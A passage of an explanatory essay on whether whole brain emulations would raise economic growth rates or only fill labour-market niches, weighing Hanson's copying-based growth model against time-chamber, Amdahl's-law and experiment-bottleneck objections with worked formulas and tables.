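# Would emulated minds speed up economic growth or only fill niches in the labour market?

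## Emulated minds, output and growth rates

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to respond to events as that person would. No one has done this with a human brain, but economists and others have debated since the 1990s how such minds would affect the world economy. Some argue that emulations would take certain valuable jobs without changing the pace of growth, while others argue that the economy would start to double in size within months.

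### What an emulation is

The term "emulation" comes from computing. A laptop can emulate a handheld game console and play the console's games, a comparison used in *How to Upload a Mind in Three Not So Easy Steps*. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, as a weather model does, from emulation, which reproduces the inner workings that cause those results, at some chosen level of detail. Emulating a brain requires a record of its neurons and their connections, plus rules for how each small part changes from one moment to the next. A computer can use these to work out what the brain does.

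Emulating a brain would not require knowing why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is, or how the parts together produce intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of synapses and cells. Hanson called the result an "upload", and he and others have also used "em".

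Brains are noisy, so an emulation and its original would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation behave in ways the original might have. An emulation would also need some way to sense and act on its surroundings. Hanson supposed that crude fingers and eyes would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, and that better robot bodies or virtual surroundings would let emulations do most other jobs. Economists can mostly set aside whether an emulation feels anything, since employers pay for what workers do.

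Three properties make such a worker economically unusual. The most important is that anyone with the file and the hardware can copy it, training included. A copy of an emulated surgeon could start work at once, whereas a new human surgeon takes decades to raise and educate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson imagined firms training a few emulations intensely and then copying the best of them. But somebody must still learn each trade before the skill can be copied, and Hanson noted in 1994 that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, which takes time however fast the learner thinks.

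An emulation could also run faster than a living brain. At a speed-up of 365, it would live a year in a day. That figure comes from the "time chamber", a thought experiment about a sealed room in which time runs fast, not from an engineering estimate. Power and heat would set the actual limit. An emulation at that speed would experience a wait of more than six minutes for a web page that loads in one second. In hours worked, it would equal 365 copies at ordinary speed. Running an emulation faster is therefore more useful than running more copies mainly in work where each step has to wait for the one before.

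*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* points out that a person who took twelve doctorates would use up their best working decades, whereas an emulation has no body to age. Its owner could also keep backups. But Hanson thought that after a few hundred or a thousand years of experience, an emulation might go mad in some unknown way or lose its ability to learn, and its owner would then have to restart from a younger backup.

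### Output and doubling times

An economy's output is the total value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next, after allowing for inflation. Since each year's growth builds on the year before, a steady growth rate implies a fixed doubling time:

years to double = 0.693 ÷ yearly growth rate

The time an economy takes to double, in years, is about 69 divided by its annual percentage growth rate, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693. Lucas (1988) uses this rule in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew by 1.4% a year in India, which doubles it in about 50 years, and by 7% a year in South Korea, which doubles it in about 10. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson took 4.3% a year as the ordinary growth of world output,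 a doubling in about 16 years. His model gives growth of 45% a year, a doubling in about 18 months, once machines can stand in for human workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years.

Lucas measured income per person, which becomes ambiguous with emulations because a copied worker may or may not count as a person. Hanson expects the number of machine minds to grow faster than the economy, so that output per mind falls while total output rises sharply. The dispute about growth concerns total output, so readers can judge it without deciding whether the average mind would be richer.

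### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a new technology raises output by 20% over ten years and then brings no further gains. Growth is about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade, then returns to its old rate. The economy stays 20% larger than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect. If the extra 1.8 points a year continued indefinitely, it would be a growth effect.

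The table shows an imagined economy that starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, roughly the long-run American rate in the figures Lucas used for 1909 to 1957. Growth compounds continuously, as in the doubling rule.

| Year | No new technology | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 135 | 162 | 162 |
| 20 | 182 | 219 | 262 |
| 50 | 448 | 538 | 1,115 |

The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so a burst of growth in the decade after the first emulations would not show which kind of effect they had. A level effect can also be large. A technology that multiplied output by 1,000 over ten years and then stopped raising it would add about 69 points a year to growth for that decade.

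Still, economists have good reason to assume at first that a given change is a level effect, and usually a minor one. In the standard growth model that Lucas reviews, a thriftier society ends up wealthier than an impatient one but does not grow faster in the long run. The same is true of a society that adopts free trade. Removing an inefficiency that reduces output by 5%, which Lucas considers enormous, adds only half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain arrives over ten years. His favourite example comes from Edward Denison, who in 1961 listed ways to raise American growth and put an upper bound on each. Abolishing all crime and reforming every criminal would add at most 0.03 of a percentage point. In that model, only faster technical progress or a faster-growing workforce raises the long-run growth rate of output. Emulation bears directly on the workforce, so it is a more serious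 candidate than most for raising that rate.

### Jobs are one question and growth another

A niche is a limited set of jobs in which emulations are worth their cost, while the rest of the economy works as before. The claim that emulations would only fill niches is therefore about jobs, while the claim that they would speed up growth is about a rate. Disproving either claim doesn't prove the other, although people often assume it does.

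Contract law, an example Hanson used in 1994, shows why. If one emulated lawyer agreed to be copied at a low enough wage, her copies could end up doing most of the contract law in the world. Suppose contract law makes up 1% of output and the copies do it for almost nothing. The freed resources could raise output elsewhere by about 1%, but only once. Emulated lawyers would have taken over the profession, but a few years later the growth rate would be the same as before.

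Hanson accepts this reasoning and argues in his IEEE Spectrum article that no improvement confined to one small sector could change the growth rate of a rich economy, because farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of activity. He argues that emulated minds could change it because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and a worker able to do nearly any job would affect all of that share.

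Even if emulated minds took every job, that alone would not be enough to raise the long-run growth rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares a large set of published models and distinguishes shifts in the level of output from changes in its growth rate. In one model, machines replace human workers perfectly and wages fall towards zero, but long-run growth does not change because production needs land, which nothing else can replace. In another, robots easily replace people in making goods, but people are still needed to make robots, so output moves to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. In other models, machines take over task after task and growth rises permanently, while human workers keep a steady share of income.

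Those models concern AI and robots in general, but their logic also applies to emulations because the equations include only how much work a machine can do and what it costs to make. Even if emulations filled only a small niche, they might still affect growth everywhere if that niche was in research.

### Substitutes, complements and elasticity

Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having more of one raises the value of the other. The same machine can substitute for some workers and complement others. Hanson gives the example of mass-produced cars in the 1920s. Machines did most of the assembly, which hurt saddle makers and stable hands. But with so many cars being made, designing them well mattered more, and the wages of designers and machinists rose. Machines compete with workers who do the same task, but by making that task cheaper, they make good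 work at other stages of production more valuable.

The elasticity of substitution measures this. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. In Trammell and Korinek's example, left shoes and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in pairs whatever the prices. Food and other goods have a low elasticity. When food was scarcer, people could not easily replace it with something else, so it took a larger share of their spending. Factory goods readily replace handmade ones, so the elasticity between them is high.

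The dividing line is 1. Take two inputs that count equally at the start, multiply one of them by 1,000 and leave the other fixed. In the standard formula that Trammell and Korinek use:

- with an elasticity of 2, output rises about 266-fold;
- with an elasticity of 1, it rises about 32-fold;
- with an elasticity of one half, it not quite doubles, and no further amount of the plentiful input can push it past double.

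An input that limits the total in this way is a bottleneck.

An emulation is by design a close substitute for the human worker it copies, at least in work that a mind can do through a screen or a robot body. It is less clear how well labour of any kind, human or emulated, can make up for a lack of other inputs, such as factories, energy, land and time for experiments to run. Trammell and Korinek report that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (machines, buildings and the like) are below 1. Because today's workforce grows slowly, that makes labour the bottleneck, and copying workers would remove it. Another input would then become scarce. Growth could stay high if people and emulations could build more of that input as fast as they copied workers. Otherwise, if the elasticity was below 1, output would eventually grow only as fast as its slowest-growing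 input.

### Who argues what, and from what evidence

Hanson is the main advocate of the view that copying emulated minds would make growth much faster, and Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* also presents copying human minds as a route to a productivity explosion. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* raises the possibility that emulations would only fill niches, but argues against it. Nick Szabo, whom that essay quotes, defends the niche view on the grounds that specialised machines would soundly beat any general intelligence in the market. *When Machines Improve Machines* also defends it, with a broader objection that applies to all digital agents. It argues that a million times as many of them writing software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy.

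No one has an emulated worker to observe. Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation in 2008 as "only a theoretical technology", and it still is, although the research has grown enough that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys brain recording, brain mapping and brain simulation as separate fields. The evidence on growth is therefore indirect, drawn from people who have worked in isolation, economic models, the price of computing and the record of past growth. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untried technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that could test them. A growth forecast based on emulation needs two such lists, one for the brain model and one for the economy.

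## The case for niches without faster growth

The best argument that emulated minds would not change the growth rate is that little valuable work consists only of thinking. On this view, an emulation that lived a year in a day would waste most of the extra time.

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* contains the most detailed version of this argument. Branwen concludes that it doesn't apply to emulations, but it is still worth examining in full because other critics believe parts of it.

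### A year inside for every day outside

The chamber comes from *Dragon Ball Z*, a Japanese cartoon about martial artists. Its door opens once a day. Two people enter, live through a full year, and come out after one day has passed outside. Nothing, including messages, enters or leaves during that year. Building a second chamber inside the first would not multiply the effect, just as emulating one computer inside another adds no speed.

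The cartoon's fighters use the chamber to train before a battle. Gwern asks what anyone else would do with it, since users would still age. Someone who spends a year inside has used up a year of life and will die a year earlier by the outside calendar. The chamber therefore brings work forward without adding to anyone's working life. In constant use by two people, it would add 730 person-years of work a year, but it would also use up about 18 careers of forty years each. An athlete injured just before the Olympics might accept that trade, but few others would have a reason to.

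Supplies are another problem. The food has to keep for a year, and growing more would take soil, lamps and a power source, perhaps a miniature nuclear plant. Gwern mentions Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat whose upkeep was a full-time job for many skilled people, so researchers who also had to farm would do little research. He supposes that no doctor would volunteer to go in, so an ordinary illness could be fatal.

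A researcher would also have to guess in advance every tool, chemical and book the year might require. If a laptop's disk fails, or the work turns out to need one figure from a colleague, the project can stall until the door opens again, even though a single email would otherwise solve the problem.

The lack of critics may be the most serious problem for research. Scientists catch many of their mistakes while explaining and defending their work. A scientist working alone can follow a bad idea for months or reinvent something that is standard in another field. Gwern links this to the theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others, which would explain why people judge their own ideas so poorly. A larger team would help, but its members could still persuade each other of wrong ideas, and some expertise would always be missing. This is Gwern's judgement rather than a measurement,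 but it can be checked against periods when whole communities of scientists lost touch with colleagues abroad.

### Work that would still pay

Some jobs would be worth the trouble. A year's head start is valuable when several groups are competing for the same prize, and money would attract volunteers. Oil companies find crews for remote rigs, and scientists compete for places at Antarctic bases. Gwern guesses that a few million dollars would cover a small group, especially if each group left its equipment for the next. Google might pay that much to have its core Android programmers clear a year's backlog of bugs overnight. A hedge fund might pay it for a year of market research before the next morning's trading, and its analysts could bring all the data they needed. The owner could auction each day's use.

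But much of the profit from such races would come at a rival's expense. A fund that spots a mispriced share a day early takes money that another fund would have made, which adds little to world output. Clearing a backlog of software bugs benefits customers, but programmers in the chamber could not release a prototype after six months and see how people used it.

Isolation would hinder pure mathematics less than almost any other field, but Gwern doubts that anyone would pay for the work, because few theorems are worth much more today than next year. Practical work would be harder, since isolated emulations can't cut a customer's hair or run a drug trial on patients outside. Even reviewing published trials would be difficult, because authors often leave out figures and the reviewer has to write to them.

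Other uses need hardly any thinking. Wine and cheese would age a year every day. A manufacturer could test how well a product lasts over 10,000 years by leaving it inside for 10,000 days, a little over 27 years. With machines or well-paid technicians to look after the animals, biologists could watch monkeys grow old in about a month. Gwern thinks research on ageing is the one use that might change society.

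But the chamber can mature wine and age monkeys quickly because it speeds up everything inside it. An emulation's speed-up applies only to its own thinking, so when an experiment has to wait for cells to grow, an emulation is worse off than a person in the chamber with the cells. Gwern's list leaves out this difference and includes only ones that favour the emulation.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, describes the chamber's limits more exactly. Speeding up part of a task cannot cut the total time below that of the part left slow. If *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

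total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, and 80% of that time is spent on thinking that a team could do in the chamber. The chamber cuts those eight years to eight days, but the other two years of building, testing and waiting for replies do not change. The project now takes two years and eight days, which is 4.9 times as fast. If thinking takes up only half of the original time, the total speed-up is 2.0.

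| Share of the work that speeds up | That part runs 10 times faster | 365 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 79 | 100 |

When 80% of the work is thinking, a mind ten times as fast as a human's gets most of the possible benefit, and going from 365 times as fast to infinitely fast adds almost nothing. For the whole project to run even half as fast as a mind sped up 365 times, thinking would have to make up 99.7% of the work. The Android programmers, for example, come back after one day with a year's worth of new code, but their colleagues still have to review it, test it, update the servers and get it to customers.

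Amdahl's law doesn't establish the niche view by itself. It limits how soon a single project can finish, but a firm might still be able to run more projects at once. The formula also holds *p* fixed, although a firm with plenty of fast thinking would rearrange its work to use more of that thinking.

Even a small overall speed-up could raise the growth rate. If every research project in the world finished twice as fast from now on, the rate of technical progress might double. The niche view therefore also requires that either thinking is a tiny share of the work in most fields or few workers get the speed-up.

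The two-person chamber meets that condition by design, since a large university employs more researchers than the chamber's 730 person-years would replace. Gwern drops the two-person limit when he discusses teams of programmers, but everyone who enters still comes from the existing workforce. The thought experiment can therefore test the value of speed, but not the effect of large numbers of copies.

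### Calculations that cannot be shared out

The chamber could hold computers as well as people. Gwern argues that this would rarely be worthwhile, because one server running for a year inside does the same work as 365 servers running for a day outside, and the outside servers don't need a portable power plant or technicians confined with them. Password guessing, for example, is easy to split among many servers. The exceptions are serial calculations, in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as simulating how a protein folds over a long period. Another exception is linear programming, a method for finding the best way to divide up limited resources, which belongs to a class of problems called P-complete. Most computer scientists believe these problems can't be split efficiently among many processors.

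Readers who discussed the essay online thought this category mattered more than Gwern allowed. One pointed out that a job that takes a day on a modern machine would have taken a year on one from twelve or thirteen years earlier, and that people find such jobs worth running. Splitting a calculation across machines also takes extra time, because they have to pass data to one another. Another reader said that preparing the pattern for a single chip took around 100 processor-years by 2006, so faster computers help engineers build faster ones.

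Gwern answers that the important serial problems usually have very fast approximate methods, and that extra computing then improves the solution only slightly. This is a good answer for scheduling deliveries, but a weaker one for checking whether a chip design contains an error, where an approximate result may be no use. Amdahl's law applies to chips too, because computing the layout is only one step in making a new generation of them. A firm that owned a computer that fast could also run these calculations on it directly, without emulating anyone, so their value is little evidence of what emulated minds would add.

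### The verdict on the chamber

Gwern concludes that a world with one or many chambers would look much like the present one. Some fields would advance in bursts as teams came out with a year's results. The economy would probably get a one-time boost while people discovered the chamber's uses. After that, the chamber would provide much the same service every year, so the boost would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

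He compares the chamber with modafinil, a drug that lets people skip a night's sleep. A user gains about eight hours, in a convenient block, without losing touch with the outside world. Assuming, for the comparison, that the drug does no harm and leaves no lost sleep to make up, it is arguably better than the chamber. Yet modafinil is popular with a few groups and has not changed the world. The comparison is a useful warning that extra hours may be less useful than they seem, but the chamber adds far more of them. It turns one day into 365, while someone who never slept again would have 24 waking hours a day instead of 16, an increase of half.

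Gwern then denies that conclusions about the chamber apply to emulations, because emulations would have internet access and the world's infrastructure, could change in ways a human can't, and would not age. He suspects that people who dismiss fast minds are picturing someone locked in the chamber. He may be right about some of them, but the most persistent objection does not depend on isolation.

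### Experiments take their own time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made that objection in *Thinkism* (Kelly, 2008), an essay about artificial intelligence. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to master biology and nanotechnology within days. Asked what would happen the day after such a machine appeared, he replied "not much".

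Kelly argued that a mind that had read every paper on human cells still could not work out how they age, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. Collecting it requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but scientists have to check them against real cells or atoms, which do not speed up.

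Kelly's AI emerges on the internet and can order any experiment, so better communications and freedom from ageing would not rebut his argument. In the terms of Amdahl's law, he claims that *p* is low in science, since he calls thinking "maybe even a small part" of it, but he doesn't estimate the share. He doesn't hold the full niche view, because he has no doubt that such an AI could speed up science and hopes that the gain would be significant. He rules out a transformation in days, but that doesn't rule out world output doubling every few years, which would be far faster growth than ever before.

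A long blog post, *Think Twice* (2013), answers that researchers can speed up experimentation in four ways: by running experiments faster, making each one more efficient, running many at once, and choosing better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Smaller apparatus would also help. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from a tower. Once a model of a process has passed its tests, researchers can run the model as fast as their computers allow. A reader of the newsletter in which Kelly republished his essay made a similar point about digital twins, detailed computer models of real things. The reader argued that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking, but conceded that no model would cover everything.

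*Think Twice* also gives examples of inventions made long after they became possible. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells appeared only in the seventeenth century. Such inventions may have come late because nobody had the idea, although a lack of money or demand could also explain the delay.

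Parallel testing helps when there are too few experiments, but it helps less when each experiment is slow. Testing 1,536 compounds at once on living cells takes as long as testing one, and experiments that depend on earlier results still have to be run one after another. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but it gives no evidence for that ratio, and an emulation is only as clever as the person it copies. An emulation would have more time to think before each experiment, which might prevent some wasted ones.

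Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, gives the strongest reply to Kelly because he accepts much of Kelly's argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he agrees that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to follow one another. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more thinking adds when everything else stays the same. Extra pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes, but he argues that extra thinking still adds a lot to biology.

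By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, produces more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Better ideas can also shorten experiments. Clinical trials are long partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

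Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. His tenfold figure is an informed guess from someone whose company sells AI, and it assumes millions of systems working side by side, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The estimate therefore combines the effects of speed, numbers and superior ability, whereas an emulation of an ordinary biologist would provide only speed and, if copied, numbers.

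### How much of the work is thinking?

Other critics have tried to estimate the share that Kelly left vague. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the obstacles to progress into five kinds: insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulatory approval. He expects AI to relieve mainly the first two. Those may account for 90% of the delay in pure mathematics, so even a perfect AI would speed up the field at most tenfold. He estimates that AI could address 30% of the delay in commercial aviation, which would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and set up production lines, and airlines would have to retrain pilots and replace whole fleets.

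Duraisamy offers these percentages as illustrations. He also gives the best reply to them, which is that the shares might change once AI passed some threshold, and that a breakthrough might produce tools that shorten the physical delays. He adds that raising scientific productivity by even 15% could have an enormous effect on output. Such a gain would be hard to notice in a laboratory, but if it lasted and made technology advance 15% faster, the economy would grow faster.

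Some of his other doubts apply to AI but not to emulations. He points out that AI systems need large amounts of training data and a clear measure of success, which his field, turbulence, lacks. An emulated turbulence researcher would start with the original's training and judgement.

The estimate is lower still for biomedical research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Doing both a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%. The long delays come from other steps: a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, recruiting patients takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics boards and peer reviewers add further waits.

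Many of those delays come partly from the reading and deciding done by grant panels, ethics boards and peer reviewers, and emulations could do that work at high speed. An emulated scientist with emulated reviewers and administrators could therefore speed up a larger share of the process than Blekhman's 5% for a research tool. Institutions would have to let emulations do these jobs, though, and work with mice would take as long as it does now.

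Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. That seems right, but the example also shows that a company can shorten the slow steps when it has a reason to, and cheap, fast thinking would give many more companies that reason.

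Computers were slow to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around the machines. Blekhman expects science to follow the same path or a slower one. This history suggests that growth might take a decade or more to respond to emulations, but it is weaker support for the claim that growth would never respond.

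### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, made a more general objection in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is part of a larger system of bodies, tools, other people and culture, so nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's conclusions that our environment, not our brains, is now the bottleneck, and that self-improving systems meet so many obstacles that their progress is linear or levels off.

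The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply denies that any major writer on the subject thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. It also points out that the program AlphaGo Zero, starting with no human games, became far better than any human at the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. Human players learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger opponents, and nobody would expect a lone human genius to reinvent all of that and beat a professional. MIRI sees no reason why general reasoning should be different from Go, since human civilisation also had to teach itself.

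However, Go is an ideal task for the time chamber because the rules and the board are inside the computer and every game produces a clear result at once. The example shows how far a mind can get when it needs nothing from outside, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to divide. Chollet's point about culture is less of a problem for emulations than for a newly built AI, because a copy of an adult scientist would start with decades of schooling and experience.

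His claim about straight-line progress bears most directly on growth, and it is hard to reconcile with the economic record. An economy is a self-improving system full of bottlenecks, yet American output compounded at roughly 3% a year for decades. The niche view could still be right without straight-line progress, as long as bottlenecks are strong enough to keep growth at its old rate after emulations arrive.

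## The case for faster growth through copying

Robin Hanson's case for faster growth depends on the number of emulations, which the time chamber cannot test. He has argued since 1994 that copying would let the supply of skilled workers grow as fast as factories could build computers, and that the economy would therefore grow much faster. The speed of emulations plays only a small part in his case. In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) treats it as a myth that faster minds alone would raise the growth rate by much.

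### A lawyer and her copies

Hanson built his 1994 argument around an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would have to start from scratch. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own brain and body, as long as its wage would cover the repayments and its living costs.

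Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and this one thinks a copy's life would be worthwhile at $10. Lenders can profit by financing more copies until the added supply of lawyers pushes the wage down to about $10. Most other lawyers may refuse such terms, but a few willing ones are enough to cause this, unless they collude to keep wages up. The profession grows, but many of its former members are out of work, and a large share of those still working are copies of this one lawyer.

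The same reasoning applies to a trade that no emulation has learned, as long as it pays more than an emulation's living and training costs. Lenders would recover the training cost the way software companies recover the cost of writing a program, by charging more for each copy than it costs to make.

Copying would stop early if nobody with the right abilities thought life at such low wages was worth living. Hanson expects this limit to weaken over time, because the people who mind low wages least would be copied most, and lenders would seek them out. He concludes that wages would fall for both humans and emulations while total wealth rose. Investors would receive much of that wealth as repayments on the loans that paid for the copies.

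### Slow beginnings

Hanson did not expect the first emulations to displace many people. They would lack ordinary bodies, which would keep them out of many jobs, and he thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Copies of one person would also tend to think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, though it might help a family of copies working as contract lawyers build a reputation.

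Early emulations would also have to learn their jobs from mostly human colleagues and manage physical processes that run at a human pace, so employers would gain little from paying for faster hardware. This supports much of the critics' case against fast minds, but only for a transitional period. As emulations became more common, whole communities of them could run at the same higher speed, so an emulation's colleagues, suppliers and managers would all keep up with it. Living cells and chemical reactions, however, would still take as long as they do now.

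The emulated workforce could therefore grow only as fast as people could arrange loans, build hardware, learn jobs and find places for new workers. Hanson's essay doesn't estimate how long any of these steps would take. He expected strong political resistance and suggested taxing emulations instead of banning them. The tax would slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than in a world without emulations.

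### The flooded plateau

Machines have replaced human workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson needed to explain why emulations would be different. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he compared the economy's tasks to a stretch of land. The highest ground represents the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. The sea covers the tasks that machines do best, and the shoreline represents tasks that people and machines do equally well. The water rises when machines get cheaper or smarter.

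When jobs differ widely in how hard they are to automate, a small improvement in machines displaces only a few workers. Those workers move to jobs that are harder to automate, where their work may pay better than before because cheap machine work makes it more valuable. Hanson thinks this describes most automation so far. He expects emulations to displace people from many jobs at once because they would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Once an emulation was cheaper than a person in one mental job, it would soon be cheaper in most others.

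He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

- Making a machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a person. Hanson thought this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. If most workers ran on computers, the cost of a new worker would fall just as fast.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster too.

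This argument requires emulations to become cheaper than human workers in a wide range of jobs at about the same time, but it doesn't require them to be cleverer than people or to become cleverer over time. If robot bodies remained expensive, people would keep many physical jobs even after emulations had taken over office work.

### A growth model with copied workers

Hanson had already put the argument into equations in 2001. He started from a standard formula for output:

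Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. Hanson set α at 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. He set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs multiplies output by only about 1.7. The 0.23 shortfall from 1 can be read as the contribution of land and other things that nobody can multiply. The elasticity of substitution between any two inputs is exactly 1, the borderline case in which a scarce input slows growth without stopping it.

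The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. Three assumptions give the growth rates of the inputs:

- Investors build ordinary capital until the last unit earns the going rate of interest. If that rate is steady, ordinary capital grows as fast as output, at rate g.
- They buy computers on the same principle. Because computers also get cheaper, their number grows faster than output, at rate g − p, where p is the growth rate of computer prices and is negative when they fall.
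- Human labour grows at the same rate as the population, h.

With *a* for the growth rate of technology, this gives g = *a* + α·h + β·g + γ·(g − p). Solving for g:

g = (*a* + α·h − γ·p) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that the population grows by 1.5% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The numerator is then about 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year.

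Emulations change the third assumption. Nobody builds them while they cost more than they can earn. Once they become worth building, investors add more until a dollar spent on an emulation earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. The supply of labour then grows at g − p, like the number of computers, and human population growth no longer matters. In the formula, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The numerator rises to about 10.4%, the denominator falls to 0.23, and output grows by 45% a year, doubling in about 18 months instead of 16 years.

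Under these assumptions, the number of emulations grows by about 80% a year and doubles in roughly ten months. Each emulation's wage halves every two years, falling at the same rate as the price of the hardware.

Some jobs might remain closed to machines, perhaps because rich people enjoy the status of having a human servant. If human-only work keeps an exponent of 0.05, growth is 31% a year and output doubles in 27 months. This is still far faster than today's growth, but it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human-only work and other inputs. If other inputs were a poorer substitute, human-only work would take a growing share of income and slow growth more.

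### Where the tenfold jump comes from

The formula also shows how much of the jump depends on cheaper hardware. The table changes only one of Hanson's numbers, how fast computer prices fall.

| Computer prices | Growth without emulations | Growth with emulations | Doubling time with emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
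| Halve every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
| Stay the same | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

If computing prices stay the same, emulations raise growth by only about half, from 2.9% to 4.3%, because the workforce can grow without more human births. The tenfold jump in this model comes almost entirely from the falling cost of computing, the second of Hanson's three reasons.

Computer prices cannot keep halving forever. If they kept halving for twenty years after emulations arrived and then levelled off, output would grow about 8,000-fold in that time, and growth would then return to 4.3% under the formula. The long-run effect would be a vastly higher level of output rather than a permanently faster growth rate.

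Growing by 45% a year also requires a lot of saving. If the return on capital is three percentage points above the growth rate, Hanson's equations imply that the economy invests about 73% of its output, compared with about 31% before emulations. The share is so high partly because the model counts hardware for new workers as investment, whereas what families spend on raising children today counts as consumption.

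Hanson thought his model probably underestimated the effect. Its exponents leave a large role for inputs that nobody can multiply. If all three exponents are a fifth larger, and technology improves more slowly so that growth before emulations doesn't change, output doubles in less than six months once emulations arrive. The main model also assumes that faster growth doesn't speed up technical progress, and it leaves out new kinds of jobs. But some of its other assumptions tend to overstate growth, because they have factories turning out machines and emulations instantly, new equipment starting work at once, and nothing wearing out.

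### When technology improves with use

In another version of the model, Hanson let technology improve through experience, which economists call learning by doing. Each doubling of the world's cumulative output raises general technology by about 17%, and each doubling of cumulative computing use cuts the price of computers by about 46%. He chose these numbers to give the same 16-year doubling time before emulations.

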